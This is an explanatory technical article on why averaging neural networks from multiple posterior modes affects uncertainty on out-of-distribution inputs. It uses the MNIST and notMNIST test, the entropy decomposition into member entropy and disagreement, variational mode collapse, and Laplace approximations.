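# Why exploring multiple posterior modes improves out-of-distribution uncertainty estimates in neural networks

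## Posteriors over network weights, their modes, and the notMNIST test

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class in its training data. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. Given a picture of the letter A, it still returns ten probabilities that add up to one, because it has no output for "none of these", and it often puts nearly all of the probability on a single digit. Researchers test for this overconfidence with notMNIST, a set of letter images in the MNIST format.

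Averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same digits, but with different final weights, usually lowers the misplaced confidence on letters. The common explanation is Bayesian. Given the training data, there is a probability distribution over possible weights, called the posterior, which has many separate peaks, or modes. According to this explanation, networks from different modes agree on digits but disagree on letters, so their average is uncertain about letters. The explanation therefore depends heavily on what counts as a mode.

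### From weights to a model average

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit a_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

The probabilities p_k are positive and sum to one for any input. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them, so they depend only on the differences between logits. If one logit out of ten exceeds the other nine by 7, its class gets a probability above 0.99. Training on digits increases that gap for digits, and no term in the training loss keeps it small for letters.

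Write θ for the weights, meaning all the adjustable numbers in the network, and D for the training data. The prior p(θ) is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing the data, very often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

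The posterior is high for weights that fit the training labels well and have a high prior density. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, write the posterior as proportional to exp(−U(θ)), where U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ). With a Gaussian prior, U is the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training moves the weights toward a low value of U, so it ends near a peak of the posterior.

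A Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior. It weights the prediction of every possible network by that network's posterior density, and in practice a finite sum replaces the integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y | x, θ_s)

Here x is a new input, y is a class, and θ_1 to θ_S are S weight settings drawn from the posterior. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) gives this model average as the standard Monte Carlo estimate.

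The average is taken over the networks' predicted probabilities, not their weights. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a bad network, because the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss, while averaging their predictions usually gives better results than either network alone. The averaged prediction can also be far less confident on an unfamiliar input. If one network gives a letter a probability of 0.98 of being a 3 and another gives it 0.98 of being an 8, the average puts about one half on each. If both give 0.98 to the 3, the average is also 0.98. The average is therefore uncertain about letters only to the extent that the networks disagree about them or are individually unsure.

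### Relabelled copies and different functions

Many of the posterior's modes differ only in the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the matrix form, in which a permutation matrix P replaces the layer's weights W_ℓ by P W_ℓ, its biases b_ℓ by P b_ℓ, and the next layer's weights W_ℓ₊₁ by W_ℓ₊₁ Pᵀ, so that the two permutations cancel. The relabelled network fits the data exactly as well as the original, and it has the same posterior density under any prior that treats the units alike.

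A layer of n units has n! orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. The network in the best-known notMNIST test has three hidden layers of 200 units each, so every solution has (200!)³, or about 5 × 10¹¹²⁴, copies that differ only in the order of their units. For three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues give 10³⁴⁹⁸ copies, while an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸².

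Even very small networks can have several posterior modes. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained 10,000 networks with two hidden units on a simple classification task. Their plot of the output weights shows the main mode and its mirror image. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) gives the example of a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, which has eight modes in its full seven-dimensional weight space.

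Visiting such copies does not change a prediction. Laurent and colleagues prove this by dividing the weight space into pieces, one for each ordering of the units. Relabelling changes neither the prediction nor the posterior density, so every piece contributes the same amount to the integral, and the model average equals the average over a single piece, suitably rescaled. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, gives the extreme case of a posterior that consists of one solution and all its relabelled copies, in equal shares. This posterior has a large spread in the weights but zero variance in the predictions. A method could find hundreds of such modes and still be as overconfident on letters as a single network.

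Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and output zero otherwise, have a further redundancy. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. The equivalent weight settings form continuous ridges, but they are not equally probable, because a Gaussian prior favours small weights.

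Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, use the word "mode" only for solutions that compute different functions, and so give different predictions. The explanation of lower confidence on letters makes sense only with this definition. Such modes arise because many functions explain a finite training set about equally well. Separate training runs do seem to reach different functions. Laurent and colleagues independently trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, on a set of photographs with 100 classes. They compared pairs of these networks and found no sign of two runs converging on the same function.

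In Rügamer's analysis, the posterior of a network with one hidden layer of exactly the right size shrinks, as the data grow without bound, to one setting of the weights and its relabelled copies, which all compute the same function. Exploring modes would then add nothing, so any benefit of model averaging on the notMNIST letters must come from what the training digits leave undetermined.

Ainsworth and colleagues argue that independently trained networks often lie in nearly a single basin of low loss once their hidden units have been matched up. After matching the units of two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they joined the networks by a straight line with no rise in loss. They also construct a counterexample in which no relabelling of the units works, and conclude that the property depends on the training procedure, not the network design. Networks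 that share a basin may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because low loss along a path shows only that the networks on it fit familiar data. Fort and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the functions along low-loss paths differ a good deal.

Whether two solutions are connected also depends on whether one evaluates a single network or a model average. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, fitted Gaussian approximations to the posterior in separate runs on CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line from one to the other. In very wide networks, the network at the centre of the Gaussian kept a low loss along the way, without any matching of units. But the model average over the Gaussian lost most of its accuracy at the halfway point, at 32 times the standard width. Solutions that share one basin as single networks can therefore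 lie in separate regions for the model average.

### How researchers obtain weight settings

Nobody can compute the integral over all weights exactly for a network of useful size, so every method approximates the posterior. The approximation that needs the least computation uses a single trained set of weights, which is S = 1 in the formula above.

Several methods spread out from one such solution:

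- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts it until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. In the common mean-field version each weight has its own independent Gaussian.
- The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on a trained solution and takes its width from the curvature of U there.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of units at each prediction and averages over many such passes.
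- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that a training run passes through near its end.

Laurent and colleagues class all four as single-mode methods. In their usual form, these methods stay near one mode by construction, so a user who wants several modes has to repeat the procedure from several starting points, as Laurent and colleagues did with ten. The relabelled copies can also harm variational inference, because a single Gaussian may settle between two equivalent modes, where the networks perform worse than at either mode. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) documents this failure.

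Samplers work differently. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each:

θ_k = θ_{k−1} − α_k ∇Ũ + √(2α_k) ε_k

In this formula, α_k is the step size, Ũ is the estimate of U from the current batch, and ε_k is standard Gaussian noise. If the step sizes shrink slowly enough, the visited weights follow the posterior across all its modes in the long run. Zhang and colleagues observe that in any practical run the small steps keep the sampler in the mode where it started. To fix this, their method, cSG-MCMC, raises the step size again at intervals.

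Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as a ball rolling over the surface U and gives the ball a new random momentum at intervals. In its standard form, it computes gradients on the full training set. HMC is exact in the limit of a long run, so researchers use it as the reference for methods that need less compute. It needs a great deal of compute itself, and an HMC study of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 used 512 of Google's TPU chips. HMC is not restricted to one mode by design, but Sommer and colleagues note that, like other samplers, it has trouble crossing between separated modes.

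Deep ensembles are the simplest way to reach several modes. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell train several networks separately, five by default, each on the whole training set but with different random initial weights and a different random data order. They then average the predicted probabilities. Training each network on a random resample of the data, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, made results worse. They note that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

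Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Other researchers interpret the method as a crude Monte Carlo estimate of the model average, with one draw per mode. This interpretation is loose because separate training runs need not reach each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. Still, a few starting points may be enough to give good estimates. Sommer and colleagues, working with small networks on regression data, got good predictions and uncertainty estimates from at most 12 separate sampling chains, although even small networks have more than 10²⁰⁰ symmetric modes. This result would be expected if most of those modes are copies of others.

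### MNIST, notMNIST and two kinds of unfamiliar input

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels. According to *EMNIST*, which later extended MNIST to letters, MNIST derives from NIST Special Database 19, a larger handwriting collection that also contains letters. MNIST is easy by current standards, but researchers still use it as a quick check on uncertainty methods, even in fields far from handwriting, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026).

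Yaroslav Bulatov announced notMNIST on his blog yaroslavvb (2011) as a harder version of MNIST, made of images of the letters A to J extracted from publicly available fonts. The same method that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST reached about 89% on notMNIST. He released about 19,000 images that he had cleaned by hand and 500,000 that he had not. By comparing his own reading of a sample with the font files, he estimated that about 0.5% of the cleaned images and 6.5% of the others were mislabelled. These errors hardly matter for testing a digit classifier, because the test requires only that the images are not digits and never uses the letter labels.

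To test uncertainty estimates, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on the MNIST digits, then ran it on the MNIST test images and on letters from notMNIST. For each image they computed the predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread. It ranges from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten digits are equally likely.

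The entropy should be low on digits, since a correct answer exists and the network has seen thousands of similar examples. No answer is correct for a letter, so confidence is always misplaced. Zhang and colleagues take the uniform distribution, which has maximum entropy, as the ideal output for letters. The test needs both digits and letters because a program that returned 0.1 for every digit on every image would get a perfect score on the letters without being able to classify digits.

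Treating a uniform prediction as ideal for every letter is a convention, and a slightly harsh one, because some letters look like digits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their networks agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. That is hard to call a mistake when the only available answers are digits. A method that gave an entropy of exactly 2.30 on every letter would be ignoring information in the image.

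A letter is an unseen-class input, meaning that it belongs to none of the training classes. Shifted inputs belong to a training class but look different from the training examples, as a blurred photograph or a tilted digit does. Experiments often include both. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) tests networks trained on MNIST on a handwritten 3 rotated to angles from −90 to 90 degrees as a shifted input, and on pictures of clothing and cursive Japanese characters as unseen classes. Fort and colleagues test networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs under 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths as shifted inputs, and on house numbers as unseen classes.

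Shifted digits and letters need different scoring. A tilted 3 is still a 3, so accuracy can still be measured, and the network's confidence should fall only as far as its accuracy does. Researchers check this with measures such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. High entropy on a shifted image that the network classifies correctly is undesirable. A letter has no correct digit label, so researchers usually check whether the entropy is high enough to tell it from a digit.

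## How averaging over weight settings changes predictive entropy

The predictive entropy of a model average is the sum of the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions and a term that measures how much those predictions disagree. The disagreement term is the entropy gained by averaging over several weight settings, and it is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution.

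### The identity and its two limits

Take M networks, called members, with equal weight. For a given image, member m gives class k the probability p_mk, and the model average gives it q_k = (1/M) Σ_m p_mk. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Disagreement D is the predictive entropy H(q) minus the mean entropy of the members, so

H(q) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + D

So far this only restates the definition of D. A different formula for D makes it useful:

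D = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / q_k)

To check the formula, split the logarithm into ln p_mk − ln q_k. The terms with ln p_mk add up to minus the mean member entropy. The terms with ln q_k add up to H(q), because averaging p_mk over the members gives q_k. The inner sum over k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so D is the members' mean distance from their average. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) call the same formula the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

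Disagreement is never negative because the function −x ln x is concave, so applying it to an average of probabilities gives at least as much as averaging the function's values at those probabilities. Summing over the classes gives H(q) ≥ (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), which means the predictive entropy is never below the members' mean entropy. The two are equal only if all members give identical probabilities. The averaged prediction may still be more confident than the least confident member.

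Disagreement is also at most ln M. Each p_mk is one of the M non-negative numbers whose average is q_k, so it cannot exceed M q_k, and every ratio inside the logarithm is at most M. Disagreement reaches ln M only if no two members put any probability on the same class.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove a slightly stronger limit, the logarithm of M or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Their proof treats D as the mutual information between a randomly chosen member and a class drawn from its prediction, which is the information that the class gives about which member it came from. This cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the member or about the class.

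### Ten digits and confident members

Suppose each member assigns probability 0.95 to one digit and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining nine. Each member's entropy is then about 0.31 nats. If all members assign 0.95 to the same digit, the average equals each member's prediction, so its entropy is also about 0.31 nats, however many members there are.

If two members predict different digits, the average assigns each of those digits a probability of 0.478, and the entropy rises to 0.94. Disagreement accounts for 0.63 of this, close to the two-member limit of ln 2, or 0.69. If five members predict five different digits, each of those digits gets a probability of 0.194 and the entropy is 1.74. The entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 when ten members predict ten different digits.

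Training networks separately does not push them toward different predictions, so five of them will rarely predict five different digits. The last column of the table shows the mean entropy when each member predicts a digit at random, independently of the others.

| Members | Limit on disagreement | Entropy if all name different digits | Mean entropy if each names a random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
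| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 2.30 | impossible | 2.08 |
| 50 | 2.30 | impossible | 2.22 |

Independent members with this level of confidence produce the highest mean entropy when they name digits at random. A letter's shape usually makes some digits more likely than others, and any preference the members share lowers the mean entropy. An ensemble of real networks this confident would therefore need more members than the table suggests to get close to 2.30.

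Predictive entropy alone doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from, so an ensemble's high entropy on letters is not by itself evidence that its members disagree. A single network that gives 0.52 to one digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has an entropy of about 1.74, the same as the averaged prediction of five confident members that each favor a different digit.

### Why extra members add less and less

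How much averaging raises entropy depends on how differently the weight settings predict, rather than on their number alone. Averaging relabelled copies of one network doesn't raise the entropy, and averaging samples from a single mode raises it little if their predictions barely vary. In the example above, averaging one network from each of two modes gives an entropy of 0.94, and so does averaging fifty from each if the predictions within a mode are identical. Adding a copy of just one of the two networks lowers the entropy to 0.88, because the average then leans toward one digit.

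Adding members does raise the entropy on average, or at least never lowers it, if the order of the members carries no information, as with separately trained networks. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, prove that under this condition the expected value of any convex loss never rises as an ensemble grows. Entropy is concave, so the same theorem with the sign reversed applies to it. They also prove a minimum gain from adding the M-th member, for losses that curve strongly enough. Applied to entropy, the minimum is proportional to

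(1 − ρ) / (M(M − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between two members' predictions. The factor 1/(M(M − 1)) is 1/2 for the second member and 1/90 for the tenth. If ρ is close to 1, as it would be for samples that all come from one narrow mode, the guaranteed gain almost vanishes at any M.

A simple rule holds when the members' predictions differ only slightly. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive the approximation

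D ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k) / q_k

in which Var(p_k) is the variance across members of the probability for class k. M independent draws, measured around their own mean, show on average a fraction 1 − 1/M of the full variance. They should therefore show about the same fraction of the disagreement that an unlimited number of members would have: half with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Christensen and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement never falls as M grows, and that its shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/M. When they corrected for this shortfall in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, disagreement stayed mostly flat as they added members.

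The 1 − 1/M rule also fits an experiment in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues averaged up to ten networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The negative log-likelihood, a convex loss, fell from 0.959 for one network to 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. Five networks therefore gave 88% of the improvement from ten, close to the 89% that the rule predicts.

The rule does not apply to confident members that disagree sharply, because their disagreement approaches its limit more slowly as members are added. In the random-digit example, disagreement would reach 1.99 with unlimited members. Five members reach 60% of that and ten reach 78%.

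A small ensemble of very confident members also gives coarse entropy estimates. Christensen and colleagues show that if every member puts all its probability on one class, the predictive entropy can take only a few values, one for each way of dividing the members' votes. With five members, the entropy is zero if they all agree and at least 0.50 otherwise. If 5% of all possible members would disagree with the rest about a letter, an ensemble of five will usually give it an entropy of exactly zero.

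### Agreement on digits, disagreement on letters

The training loss is a sum over training images, and each term is small only if the network gives a high probability to the correct digit. Networks with a low loss therefore make nearly the same predictions on the training digits, whichever mode they lie in. If every network being averaged gives the correct digit a probability of at least 0.99, so does the average, and the predictive entropy cannot exceed 0.08. Test digits resemble training digits, so the networks mostly agree on them too. The training loss includes no letters, so a low loss does not force the networks to agree on letters.

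Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out a case in which this effect is exact. The model is linear, predicting x·w from an input x and weights w, and it has more weights than training examples. Training follows the gradient of the squared error from random initial weights with standard deviation α. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to all of them. Each member keeps its random initial value there. On the training inputs this part contributes nothing and all members agree. On a new input x, the variance of their predictions is

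α² ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of x perpendicular to every training input. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 members, with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and found a median error of 1.9%.

If a pixel is zero in every image used to train a digit classifier, the loss sends no gradient to the first-layer weights attached to that pixel. Those weights keep their random initial values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. When the input is a letter with a stroke through that pixel, the weights contribute to the hidden units' inputs, and they differ from one network to the next.

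Young's formula also shows a weakness of ensembles. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ on the weights, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖P x‖². The ensemble is therefore uncertain about the right inputs, but the size of its variance depends on α, a training setting that need not match τ. If α is twice τ, the ensemble's variance is four times too large.

The posterior in the linear example is a Gaussian with only one mode, but weight settings drawn from it still disagree far from the data. Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs therefore does not require several modes. The argument for exploring several modes must be that, in real networks, weight settings from different modes disagree more than weight settings around one solution do.

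The identity holds for any set of class probabilities, including random ones, so it shows how disagreement would change the entropy but not whether the modes of a trained network disagree. Researchers have to measure that on trained networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, treat greater disagreement on unfamiliar inputs as a hypothesis to test. The identity also applies to both digits and letters, so members that disagreed about everything would raise the entropy on both, which would not help to tell digits from letters.

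### The dispute over "data" and "model" uncertainty

Many researchers call the mean member entropy aleatoric, or data, uncertainty, meaning noise that no amount of knowledge would remove. They call disagreement epistemic, or model, uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute these names. In a two-class problem, a learner that knows nothing might consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for the first class, which gives a disagreement of only 0.19 nats. A learner that knows the probability is either 0 or 1, and considers both equally plausible, has the maximum disagreement of 0.69 nats, although it knows more.

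The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit poorly when a digit classifier is shown letters. A letter has no correct digit label, so the network's uncertainty about it cannot be noise in the labels. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that with limited data, the mean member entropy is only an estimate, possibly a very inaccurate one, of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. It also rejects as misleading the common claim that only epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data. *Position* (2026) adds that the usual interpretation assumes some weight setting can represent the true process. A digit classifier fails this condition on letters because it can only output digits.

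Young criticizes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. If networks are trained on digits, more digits need not reduce their disagreement about letters, though a few labelled letters might. Disagreement can also vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. In one of Young's experiments, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the measured disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because they all learned the same uncertain prediction. Their predictive entropy stayed high, and only its division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was wrong.

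The split can also fail in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the labels are ambiguous.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to ensembles. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by retraining networks on randomly reweighted training data, and separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order. In their experiments, the seed accounted for most of the estimated uncertainty, so a deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, would capture the larger part. Their proof that the estimate approaches the Bayesian value assumes that the data determine a single correct weight setting, which is not true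 of large networks with many equivalent solutions.

The notMNIST test doesn't depend on this dispute because it measures predictive entropy, the sum of both terms. The dispute matters when researchers use disagreement alone to detect unfamiliar inputs, or attribute an ensemble's whole advantage to disagreement.

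## Why an approximation around one mode tends to be overconfident

Young's linear model shows that a method can stay near one mode without being overconfident. Still, the usual explanation for why Bayesian neural networks do worse than deep ensembles is that they stay near one mode. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives the current version of this explanation, which is that variational methods concentrate around one of the posterior's many modes and so systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Fort and colleagues had earlier proposed this as a hypothesis. The arguments for it are based on the objective that variational inference minimises, how little a narrow spread of weights changes the logits, and how ReLU networks behave far from their training data.

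### Why variational inference drops modes

Variational inference chooses its approximation q by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) ln( q(θ) / p(θ) ) dθ

The integral averages over q, so it becomes large if q puts probability on weights where p is close to zero, while regions where p is high and q is zero contribute nothing.

Suppose the posterior p over a single weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and +5. If the approximation q is the right-hand Gaussian alone, then p is almost exactly half of q wherever q has non-negligible probability, so the divergence KL(q‖p) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the whole mixture, 0 and 26, covers both modes but has a divergence of about 3.7. Narrowing it to a standard deviation of 4.2 lowers this to 3.3, the minimum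 for any Gaussian centred at zero. These divergences are higher because both Gaussians put probability in the gap between the modes, where p is about 134,000 times lower than at its peaks. The best Gaussian approximation therefore covers one mode and ignores the other half of the posterior.

Minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), would reverse the choice, because the Gaussian that matches the mixture's mean and variance would have a divergence of 0.94, compared with about 24 for the Gaussian on a single mode. But KL(p‖q) is an average over the posterior, so computing it requires the posterior samples that variational inference is meant to avoid.

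The modes also have to be far apart for a one-mode fit to be best. If they sit at −2 and +2, a broad Gaussian over both fits better, with a divergence of only about 0.2. A Gaussian can end up between two relabelled copies of one solution in the same way, a failure that *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* documents.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove a version of the argument for many weights. In their simplest example, the posterior has two equal Gaussian modes in the plane, at (−m, −m) and (m, m). When m = 3, the mean-field fit covers only one mode, and which one depends on the starting point. Mean-field approximations treat the weights as independent, so covering both modes would require each coordinate to take values near both −3 and 3. Half of the probability would then fall near (−3, 3) and (3, −3), where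 the posterior is nearly zero. The theorem applies to every approximation with independent coordinates, Gaussian or not, provided that the modes are well separated along at least two coordinates. If two modes don't overlap and each has independent coordinates, the approximation covers only the larger one, even if that mode holds just 51% of the posterior.

A more flexible family of approximations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, find that gradient training on Gaussian mixtures can lose modes even when the family could represent all of them. According to *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026), training on such mixtures avoids this collapse if it starts at a high "temperature", which flattens the peaks, and then cools on a suitable schedule.

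This argument explains less about overconfidence on the notMNIST letters than it seems to. Variational inference usually misses modes, but most of them are copies of the same network with its hidden units relabelled, so missing them doesn't change the predictions. The argument also doesn't apply to the Laplace approximation or SWAG, which stay near one solution by construction, whatever the objective.

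### How little a narrow Gaussian moves the logits

What matters for a letter is how much the predictions vary among the weights that the approximation does cover. Take a classifier with two classes, 3 and 8, and a single logit a, so that the probability of a 3 is σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Near the trained weights θ₀, the logit for a given image is approximately linear in the weights:

a(θ) ≈ a(θ₀) + dᵀ(θ − θ₀)

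The vector d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, for that image. If the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on θ₀ with covariance Σ, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean μ = a(θ₀) and variance s² = dᵀΣd. A standard approximation then gives the averaged probability:

E[σ(a)] ≈ σ( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

For a letter with μ = 5, the trained network assigns a probability of 0.993 to the 3. With a logit standard deviation of s = 1, the average probability falls only to 0.986. A sampled network predicts the 8 only if its logit is more than five standard deviations below μ, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. With s = 5, about one sampled network in six predicts the 8, and the average falls to 0.82. The average falls to 0.55 only when s is about 40.

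If a second mode, in which the logit has mean −5, gets half the weight and s = 1 in both modes, the average probability is one half. The predictive entropy is then 0.69 nats, compared with 0.07 for the first mode alone. No Gaussian centred on the first mode can bring the average down to one half, because the formula divides μ by a positive number and so never changes its sign. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) presents the same fact as an advantage, because under this approximation adding the Gaussian doesn't move the decision boundary of a two-class network, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

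Whether a single-mode approximation is overconfident on a letter thus depends on s, and the argument alone doesn't show that s is small. The variance dᵀΣd differs between images. If a letter's gradient d points along combinations of weights that the digits do not constrain, s can be large for the letter and small for digits, as in Young's linear model. The approximation has to preserve that structure in Σ for this to happen, and many approximations that take little compute do not.

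### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a single ReLU network becomes certain as its input moves away to infinity. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex and there are only finitely many, so the ray αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the logit of class k is

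f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k is the region's weight vector for that class and a_k a constant. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the winning class tends to 1.

The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, provided no region has two classes with identical weight vectors. A normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. Dividing all logits by a constant temperature, a common way to correct confidence after training, doesn't help because the gap still grows without limit.

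Hein and colleagues note that the main obstacle to applying this to images is that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. The effect can still appear at small scaling factors. For a network trained on MNIST, multiplying random noise images by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. After they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid pixel range, 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

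Letters behave differently from scaled noise. The same MNIST network had a mean confidence (the probability of its top class) of 0.99 on test digits, 0.82 on the handwritten letters of EMNIST, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on smoothed noise within the pixel range. Letters got the highest confidence of the unfamiliar sets even though they share strokes and format with digits, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distance from the digits caused the overconfidence. Retraining the network to give uniform predictions on noise, including the noise images that produce the highest confidence, lowered its mean confidence to 0.10 on ordinary noise but only to 0.75 on letters. The far-field theorem is therefore a poor explanation for overconfidence on notMNIST, whose letters are also close to digits.

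Extra modes don't remove overconfidence far from the training data either. Each member of a deep ensemble assigns a probability approaching 1 to one class along the ray, so the entropy of the averaged prediction approaches the entropy of the members' votes, which is zero if they all pick the same class. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves a related result, that uncertainty scores computed from several ReLU networks, or from repeated dropout passes, converge to fixed values as an input feature becomes extreme.

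### One Gaussian can bound the confidence

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a single Gaussian around a single solution already changes the far-field result. Their proof uses the linearised formula from above. Along the ray αx, the mean logit grows in proportion to α, but so does the gradient d, and with it the standard deviation of the logit. The ratio of the two tends to a constant, so confidence stops short of 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough, and in that case they obtain the limit

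confidence ≤ σ( ‖w‖ / √(π λ_min / 8) )

where w is the mean of the last-layer weights and λ_min is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. The Gaussian need not come from Bayes' theorem at all.

The bound is useful only when the variance is large. If ‖w‖ is 5 and λ_min is 1, the bound is 0.9997, which rules out almost nothing. If λ_min is 25, it is 0.83. The theorem covers only two classes, and *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) notes that the limiting confidence can still be well above uniform. The paper adds a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, while the variance from an ordinary Gaussian over weights grows only with the square. This makes the prediction uniform far from the training data. The method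 is still built around a single trained network.

The first of the two papers evaluates the MNIST network on EMNIST letters and on noise scaled by a factor of 2,000. The table gives the mean confidence on each set, averaged over ten trials. The last-layer Laplace approximation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The diagonal version treats all weights as uncertain and independent, while the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of the correlations within each layer.

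| Method | Digits | Letters | Scaled noise | AUROC, letters against digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 0.992 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.984 | 0.702 | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.849 | 0.877 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.929 | 0.587 | 0.556 | 0.896 |

The Kronecker-factored Gaussian lowered confidence on letters from 0.82 to 0.59 without a second mode, which is a real objection to the claim that single-mode methods must be overconfident. But it also lowered confidence on digits from 0.99 to 0.93, and the AUROC barely changed. Most of the gain came from making predictions less confident in general, which does little to distinguish letters from digits. The last-layer version distinguished them somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.920, and barely changed confidence on digits. However, its confidence on the scaled noise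 stayed at 0.999.

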